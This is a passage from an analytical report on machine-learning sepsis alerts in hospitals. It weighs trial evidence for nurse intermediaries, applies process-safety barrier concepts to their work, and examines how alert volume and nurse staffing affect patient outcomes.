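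Suppose 100 of 200 alerted patients look obviously ill. Nurses respond promptly to 80 of these and to 20 of the others. Physicians complete the bundle for 70% of the obviously ill patients and 30% of the rest, whatever the nurse does. The full bundle would then be completed for 62% of patients with a prompt response (56 + 6 out of 100) and 38% of those without one (14 + 24 out of 100). The gap is 24 percentage points, even though the nurse's response has no effect on whether the bundle is completed.

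Adjusting for vital signs and age removes some of this bias, but a nurse may also react to grey skin or confusion that nobody has recorded. Economists often deal with such problems by means of an instrumental variable. This is something that changes how the nurse responds but has no other connection with what the physician does. If *Z* is the instrument, *N* a prompt response by the nurse and *Y* a completed bundle, the simplest estimate is:

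effect of *N* on *Y* = (*Y* when *Z* = 1 − *Y* when *Z* = 0) / (*N* when *Z* = 1 − *N* when *Z* = 0)

For example, nurses might respond promptly to 70% of alerts when their other patients are stable and 50% when they are not. If physicians complete the bundle for 46% of alerted patients when the nurse's other patients are stable and 42% when they are not, dividing the 4-point difference in completion by the 20-point difference in prompt responses gives an estimate that a prompt response raises completion by 20 percentage points. This estimate applies only to alerts where the nurse's workload determined whether the response was prompt. It would be wrong if physicians were also busier when nurses' other patients were unstable, which is quite likely on a hospital ward.

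Mediation analysis, a related method, splits an alert's total effect into the part that passes through the nurse and the part that reaches the physician some other way, such as a notice in the record. It too assumes that no unrecorded feature of the patient influences both the nurse and the physician. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* cites work on both methods. An earlier paper from the same group, *Value of Algorithm-Enabled Process Innovation*, examines how the benefit of redesigning roles around a sepsis algorithm depends on workload and accuracy.

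The same bias affects a study of TREWS, a machine learning system that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. According to Boussina and colleagues' summary, patients died less often when a clinician confirmed the alert. But clinicians probably confirm alerts most readily for patients with a clear and treatable infection.

### A model that reads nurses' records

In CONCERN, nurses contribute before the alert instead of after it. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and write more notes, and the model uses these patterns in the record to estimate the patient's risk. Everyone caring for the patient can see the estimate, without anyone assigned to screen it.

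In a trial of CONCERN published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Rossetti and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems, covering 60,893 hospital stays. The risk of death was about 36% lower on the units with CONCERN, and stays were about 11% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, which supports Kollef and colleagues' doubts about counting such transfers as failures.

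CONCERN had no intermediary, yet its trial found a larger reduction in deaths than any other randomised trial described here. That counts against the idea that an alert needs an intermediary to work. The model still depended on nurses' work, because it had no signal to use unless they noticed something and acted on it. A hospital that cut back on observations to save nurses' time could therefore weaken the model too.

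### Duke's own figures

Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) credits Sepsis Watch with an 89% rise in SEP-1 bundle compliance and a 27% fall in observed-to-expected mortality at Duke University Hospital since 2018. The executive summary gives no method or starting rates for either figure.

The 89% is almost certainly a relative increase. Sendak and colleagues report that between March and August 2018, before the launch, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures on time. That rate could not rise by 89 percentage points. SEP-1 covers more steps than these three, so its starting rate was probably lower. A rise from 30% to 57%, for example, would be an increase of about 89%.

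Observed-to-expected mortality is the number of deaths divided by the number that a statistical model predicts for equally ill patients. It can fall because fewer patients die or because the prediction goes up. If 100 patients died before a change and 100 died after it, but fuller records of organ failure raised the expected deaths from 100 to 137, the ratio would fall by 27%. There is no evidence that this happened at Duke, but sepsis programmes do change what staff write down. Umscheid and colleagues found that clinicians at Pennsylvania recorded sepsis more often after their alert went live.

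Duke registered a study of patient outcomes for Sepsis Watch. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists it as completed, with 32,003 patients in a single group and no control group, but shows no results. Boussina and colleagues wrote in their January 2024 COMPOSER study that no patient outcomes had yet been published for Sepsis Watch.

Sendak and colleagues explain that Duke didn't randomise because the small group of nurses trained intensively in the tool could hardly have ignored that training when dealing with patients in a control group. The team chose instead to compare results before and after the launch, and suggested that a later trial could randomise whole sites.

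Such a comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed. At Duke, that included the model, the fixed rules, the nurses' calls, the training and weekly compliance reports. The hospital also knew that the government was moving towards publishing SEP-1 results, which gave managers a reason to improve with or without the app. Even if the 27% figure were accurate, it could not show how many lives the nurses saved. To measure that, Duke would have needed a period in which the same alerts went directly to physicians.

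### Whether bundle compliance saves lives

Several of these studies measure compliance with the sepsis bundle because it changes faster than mortality. Compliance is a useful measure only if it improves survival, and researchers disagree about whether it does. In a 2025 systematic review in the Annals of Internal Medicine, Ford and colleagues found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that complying with SEP-1, or introducing it, lowers mortality.

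Patients who receive the full bundle often have lower mortality, but they may also be easier to diagnose. Rhee and colleagues reported in 2025 that patients with complicated symptoms were less likely to receive compliant care. After accounting for such differences, they no longer found a link between compliance and survival.

The alert studies had mixed results. The reminder pages improved compliance but had no visible effect on deaths. *Does use of electronic alerts for systemic inflammatory response* covered 8,146 patients and found no significant association between mortality and the time from alert to antibiotics. That result may hide a benefit of faster treatment, because physicians tend to treat the sickest patients first.

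COMPOSER appears to be a counterexample, since compliance rose and mortality fell, but the rise in compliance seems too small to explain the fall in deaths. A five-point rise among 1,152 patients means about 58 more people received the complete bundle. To explain 22 fewer deaths, the bundle would have had to save more than a third of those 58, when the model predicted that only about 11% of all patients would die. Part of the gap could come from earlier antibiotics for patients who still missed some other item, or from an overestimate of how many patients would have died without the tool.

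Sepsis still requires antibiotics. The dispute is about applying a fixed set of steps to everyone who meets the criteria. In the reminder trial, clinicians had thought sepsis likely in every patient, yet about a third of the patients stopped antibiotics within 48 hours. A nurse who raises compliance may therefore speed up treatment for some patients and add unnecessary treatment for others.

### Comparing the studies

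| Study | Who received the alert | Design and size | Treatment | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duke's earlier alert | Bedside nurses | Before and after, 85,322 patients | Not given | No clear change in deaths or transfers combined |
| Leisman and colleagues | Responsible clinicians | Alternating weeks, 1,377 patients | Full bundle on time: 22.7% against 17.1% | 8.4% against 8.3% |
| Kollef and colleagues | Rapid response nurse | Randomised, 571 patients | New antibiotics: 32.2% against 42.5% | 7.3% against 7.7% |
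| Stanford trial | Crisis nurse, and physicians on medical teams | Randomised, 1,123 patients | New antibiotics: 35% against 37% | 6.2% against 6.8% |
| Umscheid and colleagues | Physician, bedside nurse and coordinator | Before and after, 1,140 patients | Antibiotic orders: 23% against 13% | Lower, but not significantly |
| Boussina and colleagues | Emergency nurses | Before and after, 6,217 patients | Bundle compliance: 53.4% against 48.4% expected | 9.5% against 11.4% expected |
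| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurses | Staggered start, 43,949 hospital stays | Not given | Risk 16% lower |
| CONCERN | Whole care team | Randomised by unit, 60,893 hospital stays | Not given | Risk about 36% lower |

Alerts with a nurse intermediary did not consistently do better than the others in the table. Rapid response nurses made little difference in St. Louis and at Stanford, while reminders to clinicians improved treatment and CONCERN reduced deaths. The favourable results for nurse intermediaries come from studies at Kaiser and in San Diego, neither of which was randomised.

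The trials also differed in how long patients waited for antibiotics without the intervention. In a Thai trial described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, patients without the alert received antibiotics a median of 50 minutes after triage, and the alert saved only four minutes. In the pharmacist trial, the comparison patients waited three hours, and the intervention saved 42 minutes. The pharmacist trial had more delay to remove, so its larger saving doesn't mean that pharmacists were ten times as effective as the Thai hospital's approach.

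The comparison supports only fairly modest conclusions. Frequent alerts to busy nurses tend to fail. An assigned person can increase contact with physicians, and a required meeting probably speeds up treatment. The studies are not enough to estimate how many lives a nurse intermediary saves, or to show that a hospital would do worse by sending the same alerts directly to physicians.

The New York trial, SEPTIC, addresses that last question. *Pragmatic, multicentre, factorial, randomised controlled trial of sepsis electronic prompting*, by Brodie, Sharma and colleagues, sets out its protocol. According to the registration reproduced by Syfrah (2023), the trial randomly assigned inpatients to no alert, an alert to the nurse, an alert to the prescribing clinician, or alerts to both. It included 12,284 inpatients at NewYork-Presbyterian, and BiotechHunter's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely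 Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* lists another 25,668 patients in emergency departments. Both parts finished in July 2024. The main measure for inpatients is whether they had a lactate test, two blood cultures and a new intravenous antibiotic within three hours.

With four groups, researchers can calculate how much a nurse alert adds with and without a clinician alert. In an invented example, 30% of patients are treated on time with no alert, 34% with a nurse alert, 35% with a clinician alert and 36% with both. The nurse alert adds four percentage points by itself but only one when the clinician also has an alert, so the two alerts largely duplicate each other.

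Even so, SEPTIC tests a pop-up that appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient with signs of inflammation. This pop-up is closer to Duke's old alert than to a rapid response nurse who reads the record and phones a physician. A poor result for the nurse alert would therefore not show whether a dedicated intermediary helps.

Tundra Space's *CCAT Hospital-Onset Sepsis Systematic Detection and Structured Interventions* describes a smaller trial, due to start in October 2026, that comes closer to testing the nurse's judgment. In the planned trial of 3,700 patients, a commercial sepsis score alerts the bedside nurse, who can decline the alert. If the investigators record what happens to patients whose alerts nurses decline, they could count how often the nurses were right to decline them.

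## Whether this work counts as a safety barrier

The outcome studies cannot show how much a nurse intermediary adds. Safety engineers in the chemical and oil industries judge this kind of check by naming a particular accident, listing what stands between it and the people it could hurt, and deciding how much to rely on each item. By their standards, a nurse's review of sepsis alerts is a useful safeguard, but a hospital would have trouble showing that it is a barrier that can be relied on by itself.

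### What engineers count as a barrier

A safety barrier either prevents an accident from starting or protects people once it has started, according to Hollnagel's *Barriers and Accident Prevention* (2004), a book meant for hospitals as well as industry. The book distinguishes four kinds of barrier, which Sklet summarises in *Safety barriers* (2006). A wall physically blocks an event, and an interlock keeps a machine from running until a condition is met. A warning sign depends on someone interpreting it, and a rule works only if people know it. A sepsis alert is closest to the warning sign, and Duke's instruction to phone about every high-risk patient is a rule.

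Sklet's own definition requires that people planned the barrier at least partly to reduce risk, and that it affects the accident directly. Anything that only makes a barrier work better or worse is a "risk influencing factor". Duke planned the nurse's phone call, so the call qualifies as a barrier. The chart review that nurses improvised would not have qualified until Duke made it part of the procedure, even if it was already preventing mistakes. The nurses' efforts to win physicians' trust would count as a risk influencing factor.

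Counting only planned checks as safety barriers seems too strict for finding out what keeps patients safe, since an improvised check can also catch an error. The restriction makes more sense for deciding what to rely on, because managers who never planned a check may not notice when staff stop doing it.

Chemical plants apply a tougher standard in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified method of estimating risk. CCPS, the American chemical engineers' centre for process safety, defines an independent protection layer as a "device, system, or action" that can keep a scenario from reaching its harmful end, regardless of what started it or what the other layers do. AIChE's *LOPA* requires a layer to be effective, meaning it prevents the harm if it works as designed; independent of the initiating event and the other layers; and auditable, meaning someone can check that it is in place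 and working.

Independence matters because engineers multiply the layers' failure rates. Suppose a storage tank starts to overfill once every 10 years. If the operator misses the alarm one time in 10 and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100, the tank should overflow once every 10,000 years. But if the alarm and the shut-off both use the same level gauge, one faulty gauge disables both, and overflows could be far more common.

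Engineers can count a person as a protection layer, but they credit people with little risk reduction. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) estimates that a plant operator who responds to an alarm under the best conditions fails about one time in 20, which engineers normally round up to one in 10. Some companies don't count operators as a layer. To count, an operator must have time to notice the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. The plant must also show that its operators can do this, for example by having each one practise the response about once a year. Fatigue can multiply the error rate by up to 20, and a badly managed workload by up to 10.

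*The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017) gives the example of a crane driver who hears an overload alarm. The driver should understand the alarm within one second and be able to stop the crane within three, without having to judge whether stopping is necessary. By contrast, a nurse's review of a sepsis alert is almost entirely judgment. McLeod and Randle use "safeguard" for a control that supports the barriers but can't meet the full standard for a barrier. A safeguard still needs an owner and regular checks, but an organisation should not make it the main protection. MDDUS's *Building barriers* applies the same distinction to patient safety, with the example of a secure ward door that protects less well when staff let strangers follow them in.

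### Needless treatment after a false alert

When a model flags a patient who does not have sepsis, the patient may get antibiotics or a large volume of fluid they do not need. The harm depends on the patient. That much fluid could be dangerous for someone whose kidneys have failed, like Adam Hart's patient with the dialysis catheter. Even for patients who do have sepsis, recent trials have not settled whether more or less fluid early on is better, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review.

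A nurse can prevent needless treatment by withholding the alert or by giving the physician a reason not to treat. The kidney nurses at Hospital Y in England could withhold alerts. When Duke launched its tool, the nurses there could not, so the physician was the barrier against needless treatment and the nurse supplied information. The nurse's call might have increased the risk of needless treatment, because physicians paid more attention to a person than to a pop-up, even when the alert was false.

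The nurse's review is only partly independent of the model, since both use the patient's record. One of the quality criteria that Sklet takes from Hollnagel is that a single cause must not affect two barriers. If a laboratory files a high lactate result in the wrong patient's record, the error affects both the model and a nurse reading that record from another floor. A nurse at the bedside might notice that the patient looks well. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, give a similar example involving fluids. Records can't capture all the fluid a patient loses, so software may suggest giving more when a clinician can see that the patient is already waterlogged.

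Still, a remote nurse has some information that the model lacks. Sandhu's list of inputs for Sepsis Watch includes age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines, but not the written notes that one nurse relied on most. A nurse could spot a false alert by reading in the notes that a patient has run up several flights of stairs or has had a fast pulse for years.

This advantage disappears if the nurse simply trusts the score. Nurses told Sandhu that a colleague unfamiliar with sepsis might rely too heavily on the model and not think critically. Such a nurse would pass the model's mistakes on to the physician, who might take the nurse's call as a second opinion.

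An audit would also be difficult because the hospital would need to find out which of the withheld alerts were false, then estimate how many of those would have led to needless treatment if the physician had seen them.

### A true alert that nobody acts on

One nurse in Sandhu's study described the role as "that second check". At Duke, this check could catch a patient the physician had overlooked, but it was unlikely to reverse a mistaken decision to rule out sepsis, because the nurses deferred to physicians.

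When nurses defer to physicians, the two checks can fail on the same patients, leaving many more untreated. Suppose that physicians would fail to act on 30 of every 100 true alerts, and that the nurse corrects 90% of those failures. If the nurse's success did not depend on why the physician had failed to act, three patients would go untreated. But suppose that in 10 of the 30 cases the physician has wrongly ruled out sepsis, and that the nurse always defers in those cases. The nurse then corrects 18 of the other 20, so 12 patients go untreated instead of three.

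The notes give the nurse information that the model lacks, so reading them makes the nurse more independent of the model. But the notes are written by the emergency staff whose decisions the nurse is supposed to check, so reading them also makes the nurse less independent of those staff. If a physician has written that a fever is due to influenza, for example, a nurse who relies on that note will probably agree.

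Process-safety engineers have strict rules about whether a person counts as independent protection against someone else's mistake. Bridges and Clark assume that if one member of a work group makes the initial mistake, nobody else in the group can count as protection against it, including supervisors. They usually extend the rule to separate departments whose staff have come to trust each other. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of the British workplace safety regulator HSE, calls it "problematic" to show that an operator is independent. Duke's rapid response nurses were largely independent at the start, since they came from another unit and hardly knew the emergency physicians. But they needed the physicians' trust before anyone would listen to them, and an engineer would treat that trust as a reason to rely on the nurses less.

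The nurse also has to act in time. In a chemical plant, engineers compare the operator's total response time with the time left before the accident. Sepsis has no such fixed limit. The three-hour deadline for the bundle is a treatment target, not the point at which harm begins. At Duke, nurses sometimes waited for more results before calling, and could wait another hour or two for a busy physician. Waiting for a blood result helps the nurse recognise a false alert but delays treatment if the alert is true, so no single rule about when to call can give the best protection against both false alerts and late treatment.

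Under Hollnagel's criteria, using a barrier must not cause another accident. A nurse's call about possible sepsis could do so by distracting an attending who is resuscitating another patient. Nurses who delayed their calls reduced that risk.

This part of the work is easier to audit than withholding alerts. The app showed who was still waiting for a decision and which bundle items were unfinished. Sendak and colleagues report that Duke's monthly committee discussed individual failures of diagnosis and treatment, and that an outside monitoring board, which included the chief nursing officer, oversaw the tool's safety. Duke did not publish a failure rate for the nurses, such as how often a true alert reached the physician too late.

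Tracking the bundle comes closest of the nurses' tasks to passing all three tests. A missing antibiotic is a specific problem with a deadline, and the nurse can see it on the screen without judging whether the patient has sepsis. The skilled part of the job, deciding what an alert means and persuading a physician, does much worse on the tests.

This result may reflect the limits of the tests as much as the nurses' work. The Health and Safety Laboratory warns that LOPA does not suit complex systems, where failures often depend on each other. An emergency physician's response to an alert would fail the tests too, since the physician reads much of the same record and nobody has measured how often that response fails. Hospitals have to rely on people whose judgment overlaps, but they can't multiply the failure rates of the model, the nurse and the physician as if the three failed independently.

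### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when a nurse's review would help. Only the PPV in it is a Duke figure, and the rest of the numbers are invented:

- The model flags 100 patients at a PPV of 20%, so 20 have sepsis and 80 do not.
- The nurse may withhold alerts, which Duke's launch rules did not allow. The review removes half of the 80 false alerts and wrongly holds back one of the 20 true ones.
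- Physicians act on 90% of the nurse's true calls, in time for treatment to help.
- To begin with, physicians find no sepsis without a prompt.

The nurse makes 59 calls, 19 of them about patients who have sepsis. True alerts rise from 20% to 32% of those reaching the physician. Physicians act on 90% of the true alerts, or about 17 patients (0.9 × 19 = 17.1).

Without the nurse, all 20 true alerts go to the physician. If physicians act on a share *h* of them, 20*h* patients get a response. The nurse's review stops helping once *h* reaches 17.1/20, or about 85%. Above that, fewer patients get a response with the review than without it, because the nurse mistakenly dismisses one alert and physicians reject some of the nurse's calls.

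Physicians do find sepsis unprompted, of course, and often suspect it before the alert. If they would find a share *u* of the remaining patients in either case, the number of extra patients treated because of the nurse is:

extra patients = (1 − *u*) × (17.1 − 20*h*)

| Direct alerts that physicians heed | Extra patients if physicians find none unprompted | Extra patients if they find half unprompted |
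| --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | 14 | 7 |
| 50% | 7 | 4 |
| 85.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 2 fewer | 1 fewer |

The 14% comes from Duke's earlier alert, whose pop-ups staff cancelled 86% of the time. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because the pop-ups went mainly to bedside nurses and some patients set off more than 100 a day, so staff may often have been cancelling repeats. A hospital that sends physicians a few well-chosen alerts could do much better, and would then gain less from adding a nurse.

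Delays reduce the nurse's benefit. If one in ten of the calls that physicians would have acted on comes too late to help, the nurse's calls help about 15 patients instead of 17, and direct alerts would work just as well if physicians heeded 77% of them. Under Duke's launch rules, by contrast, the nurse would have called physicians about all 100 patients. At the same 90% rate, physicians would have acted on 18 of those with sepsis, but they would also have discussed all 80 false alerts.

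Needless treatment has to be calculated separately. Suppose physicians receive 80 false alerts directly and treat 10% of those patients, or 8. If a nurse instead calls them about only 40 of the patients and they still treat 10%, they treat 4 needlessly. But if the nurse's call persuades them to treat 25%, they treat 10. Halving the false alerts therefore reduces needless treatment only if a call makes physicians less than twice as likely to treat a patient who doesn't have sepsis than an alert would.

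### Why safety analyses miss the work

In the example, the model's sensitivity and PPV are the same whether physicians act on 3 patients with sepsis or 17, because neither measures what happens after the model scores a patient.

Duke's documentation includes a one-page "Model Facts" sheet for clinicians, which Sendak and colleagues modelled on a medicine label. It gives an AUC of 0.88 on held-out past records and 0.94 on later emergency visits. According to the sheet, the model's scores come without an explanation, and clinicians are expected to put them in context before making a diagnosis. The sheet has no figure for how reliably clinicians do this. A drug label has a similar gap, since it doesn't show how often a hospital's own nurses give the right dose.

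Outcome figures include the effect of the staff's work, but people usually credit the result to the tool. Duke's reported fall in mortality appears under the name Sepsis Watch, although nurses' calls were part of the programme. In the TREWS study, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, treats this as evidence that an AI-driven alert with a suitable response protocol can improve outcomes. But patients in both groups had an alert, so the alert alone cannot explain the difference.

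Engineers usually argue for a system's safety in a safety case, a document that gives the reasons and evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Habli and colleagues note that when a clinician makes the final decision, the system that needs a safety case includes the clinician. They add that a clinician who takes the time to form a separate opinion gets little from the AI, while one who accepts its advice blindly provides no check. A nurse intermediary eases this problem by spending time that the physician doesn't have, but the safety case then depends on the nurse having that time. The safety case would need to state, for example, how soon a nurse reviews each alert and what happens when no nurse is free.

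### A published hazard analysis

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) carried out an unusually explicit safety analysis of the AI Clinician, a sepsis tool. The tool recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients in intensive care, so it poses different hazards from an alert. It was a research system that nobody was using to treat patients.

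With the help of clinical experts, Festor and colleagues defined four hazards:

- giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure;
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure;
- giving no fluid to a patient whose blood pressure and central venous pressure (a rough guide to fluid volume) are both low;
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who already has too much.

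They then looked for these decisions in 984,269 data points from past patients. Human clinicians had made one of the four in 21,489 cases, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician recommended such decisions in 20,079 cases. The team retrained the system with a penalty for each hazardous decision, and the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' figure.

All four hazards concern the dose, and the safety constraints apply to the model. The analysis compares what the software recommended with what clinicians gave, so it counts a dangerous recommendation that any nurse would question the same as one that nurses would miss. It does not model the barrier that staff provide by checking, such as when a nurse about to start the fluid notices a problem and calls the physician. Festor and colleagues left field testing for later and wrote that human factors are central to such systems, so this omission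 reflects the project's stage more than an oversight.

The data also left out clinicians' reasons. Doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high in a patient whose brain arteries have gone into spasm after a bleed, and the analysis could count this as a hazardous decision. Some patients with untreated low blood pressure may have been dying, and staff may have stopped trying to prolong their lives. The 12% difference may partly reflect sensible decisions by clinicians who knew things that weren't in the data.

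The hazard of giving too much fluid resembles Hart's case, but the rule against it would not have protected his patient. It applies only after a patient has gained more than 10 litres of fluid and has a high central venous pressure. A dialysis patient who has just arrived by ambulance may have neither reading on file. Festor and colleagues suggest adding hazards, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure, and their method would allow this. Hart could see the catheter, but each new rule would still work only if the relevant fact were in the record.

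### How a functional resonance model would include the work

Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) starts from the work people do. An analyst divides that work into functions, such as taking a pulse or phoning a physician, and describes six aspects of each. One function's output can become another's input, resource or other aspect. The analyst then asks how ordinary variation in one function affects the rest. "Resonance" occurs when several small variations combine into a large one.

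For Sepsis Watch, the nurse's review and call could be a single function:

| Aspect | What it would contain |
| --- | --- |
| Input | A red or black card on the screen |
| Output | A physician who knows about the patient and why the nurse is concerned |
| Precondition | An up-to-date record and the name of the responsible physician |
| Resource | The nurse's time and experience, the patient's notes, a phone |
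| Control | The rules on whom to call about and the ban on diagnosing |
| Time | The patient's condition, the next shift change and the physician's other emergencies |

The model would link this function to the work before it, such as charting a pulse and keeping the data current, and to the physician's decision and the treatment after it.

Suppose the department is crowded. A bedside nurse charts a pulse 20 minutes late, so the score rises late. The rapid response nurse finds little in the record and waits 40 minutes for a blood result. The physicians are then changing shifts, so the nurse waits another 30 minutes before calling. The delays add up to an hour and a half, although everyone acted reasonably and no single delay looks serious. An analysis that treated the three delays as unrelated would underestimate how often they occur together, because crowding makes all of them more likely.

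FRAM does not estimate how often this happens, and the model's quality depends on how well the analyst knows the work as it is actually done. The field studies at Duke would supply much of that knowledge, including the chart review that the designers did not anticipate. McLeod and Randle suggest that a barrier analysis could build on a FRAM model by looking for controls that detect and dampen such a build-up. At Duke, one such control might be a second nurse who steps in when a patient has waited more than 30 minutes for a call.

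### The moral crumple zone

Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame instead protects the technology's reputation and the organisation that built or bought it.

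A nurse intermediary can be blamed for either kind of error. If the nurse withholds an alert and the patient turns out to have sepsis, the log shows a correct alert and the name of the person who dismissed it. If the nurse passes on a false alert and the patient is harmed by needless treatment, an investigator can ask why the chart review didn't catch it. The nurse may have been busy with other work, but the alert log won't show that.

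Habli and colleagues explain why such blame can be unfair, though they do not use Elish's term. Philosophers commonly hold people responsible for an action only if they controlled it and understood well enough what they were doing. Duke's nurses could not change a score, see how the model had reached it or order treatment. They did control whether and when to call, so they had some responsibility. Habli and colleagues argue that judgments about accountability for harm should also include the developers and safety engineers.

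Physicians at Duke feared lawsuits if they declined to treat a flagged patient, and Melissa Beebe, in Sacramento, feared discipline if she wrongly overrode an alert. Neither example shows that anyone took the blame for a sepsis model's error. The fear can still affect patients, because a nurse or physician who expects blame for dismissing an alert has a reason to treat when in doubt.

Calling the nurse a safety barrier could make this worse if the hospital changes only the label. Under McLeod and Randle's rules, however, every barrier needs an owner, who is rarely the person performing the task and must be senior enough to keep the barrier supported and working. If a nurse covering two units missed an alert, the hospital would then have to ask the owner why one person was covering both.

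## What happens when the work is cut or designed out

None of the studies described here removed a nurse intermediary from a working alert system and measured what happened to patients. The closest evidence comes from changes hospitals made for other reasons, such as a new way of delivering alerts or a cut in nursing hours. It can show how the work might fail and why managers might not notice, but not how many patients would be harmed.

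### Sepsis Watch 2.0 at Duke Regional Hospital

On 24 June 2024 Duke launched Sepsis Watch 2.0, a new version of its tool, in the emergency department and four inpatient units of Duke Regional Hospital. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, staff can view alerts in a web application with columns of patient cards, much like the original, or receive them on a pager. Each pager message labels the patient as high risk or as already meeting the definition of sepsis. If the patient meets the definition, the message also lists the criteria met.

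A page could go straight to a physician, but the institute's written account does not establish that it did. It refers to a pager number and to "clinical teams" who responded, and either could mean a rapid response nurse. Duke Regional changed how alerts arrive, but the account is not evidence that it removed the nurse.

In the first 60 days, the system sent 614 pages about 436 patient encounters. The emergency department received 387 of those pages, or about 6.5 a day, compared with about 21 flagged patients a day in the original pilot. Fixed rules had flagged two thirds of the patients in the pilot, whereas about 80% of the emergency department pages at Duke Regional were predictions of high risk. A physician can check a fixed rule against the patient's record, so the pages at Duke Regional probably needed more interpretation than the pilot's flags.

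The inpatient units had fewer pages than the emergency department, but their 227 pages concerned only 72 patients, or about three pages each, compared with about one per emergency patient. A pager may interrupt someone each time a patient's score crosses the threshold, while a screen of cards can keep showing that patient as a single card.

Of the 376 emergency patients who triggered a page, 131 (35%) had septicaemia among the diagnoses recorded for the visit. Someone still had to sort these patients from the rest, no matter who carried the pager. The in-hospital death rate was 8% for paged emergency patients and 14% for paged inpatients, but without a comparison group these figures can't show whether the pages helped. The institute was still comparing bundle compliance, intensive care use and deaths before and after the launch.

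Duke had earlier planned to give nurses a larger role. The trial record reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes a second phase of the original Sepsis Watch, in which rapid response nurses could order treatment themselves under a protocol. Nurses would have remained part of the process but would no longer have had to wait for a physician.

### Sepsis alerts early in the pandemic

Alert volume can change quickly, as it did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) followed the first version of Epic's sepsis model in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. It compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

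| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, and two weeks later the daily total of alerts had reached 1,504. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If a hospital had cut its nursing staff in proportion to its patient numbers, each nurse would have faced more than twice as many alerts as before.

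Wong and colleagues applied one threshold to every hospital's scores and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Their figures therefore show how much the model's output changed, but nurses may have received a different number of alerts. The study also did not evaluate accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the hospitals' sepsis procedures, designed mainly for bacterial infections, may not have suited patients with a virus.

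The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses said there were too many. Nobody has published how the pause affected patients. It may have delayed treatment for some and spared others needless antibiotics. But the episode does show nurses noticing that a model's behaviour had changed, a job that few specifications mention. A hospital that sent its alerts to people who had learned to ignore them might have taken longer to notice the change.

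### Nurse staffing and deaths from sepsis

Research on staffing covers far more patients but provides less information about alerts. *Association of Registered Nurse Staffing With Mortality Risk of Medicare Beneficiaries* (Cimiotti, Becker and colleagues, 2022) covers 702,140 sepsis patients aged 65 and over at 1,958 American hospitals in 2018. Registered nurses at these hospitals provided an average of 6.2 hours of care per patient per day, and 26% of the patients died within 60 days of admission.

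After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, each extra hour of nursing was associated with 3% lower odds of death. At a death rate of 26%, that is about six fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. A ten-point rise in a hospital's SEP-1 score was associated with 2% lower odds. Cimiotti and colleagues project that about 6,360 fewer of these patients would have died if every hospital had provided at least nine hours of nursing. This projection assumes that the link is causal.

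Cimiotti and colleagues summarise earlier work by the same group, in which each additional patient per nurse was associated with a 12% higher likelihood of dying in hospital and a 7% higher likelihood of dying within 60 days. They also cite a national survey in which 58% of emergency physician directors and 48% of nurse managers named nurse staffing as the main cause of delays in treating sepsis.

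Hospitals with more nurses may also have better equipment, better managers or richer patients, and adjustment may not remove all the effects of these differences from the results. Before adjustment, the link between nursing hours and deaths was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. In *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, an editorial on nurse staffing and AI, Park and Newbold (2026) note that the wider evidence on staffing and outcomes is observational. They do not dismiss that evidence, but they also do not think that meeting a staffing ratio is enough. They cite a survey of 122 British acute hospitals in which 82% of wards met the recommended ratio by day, yet the hospitals together were about 12% short of the nursing hours their patients needed.

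Average staffing is also a poor measure of the loss of an intermediary, because it would barely change. Suppose a hospital with 300 inpatients always has one nurse on duty to review alerts, and then cuts the role. It loses 24 nursing hours a day, or 0.08 hours per patient. On Cimiotti and colleagues' estimate, the odds of death would rise by about a quarter of one per cent. That calculation assumes that an hour spent reviewing alerts has the same effect as an average hour of nursing, but its effect on sepsis patients could be much larger or close to nothing. If the hospital moved the nurse to a ward instead, its average staffing would not change.

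### Cutting nursing costs with predictions

Hospitals also use prediction to decide how many nurses they need. The share of hospitals using predictive AI for scheduling rose from 51% in 2023 to 67% in 2024, according to American Hospital Association figures that Park and Newbold cite.

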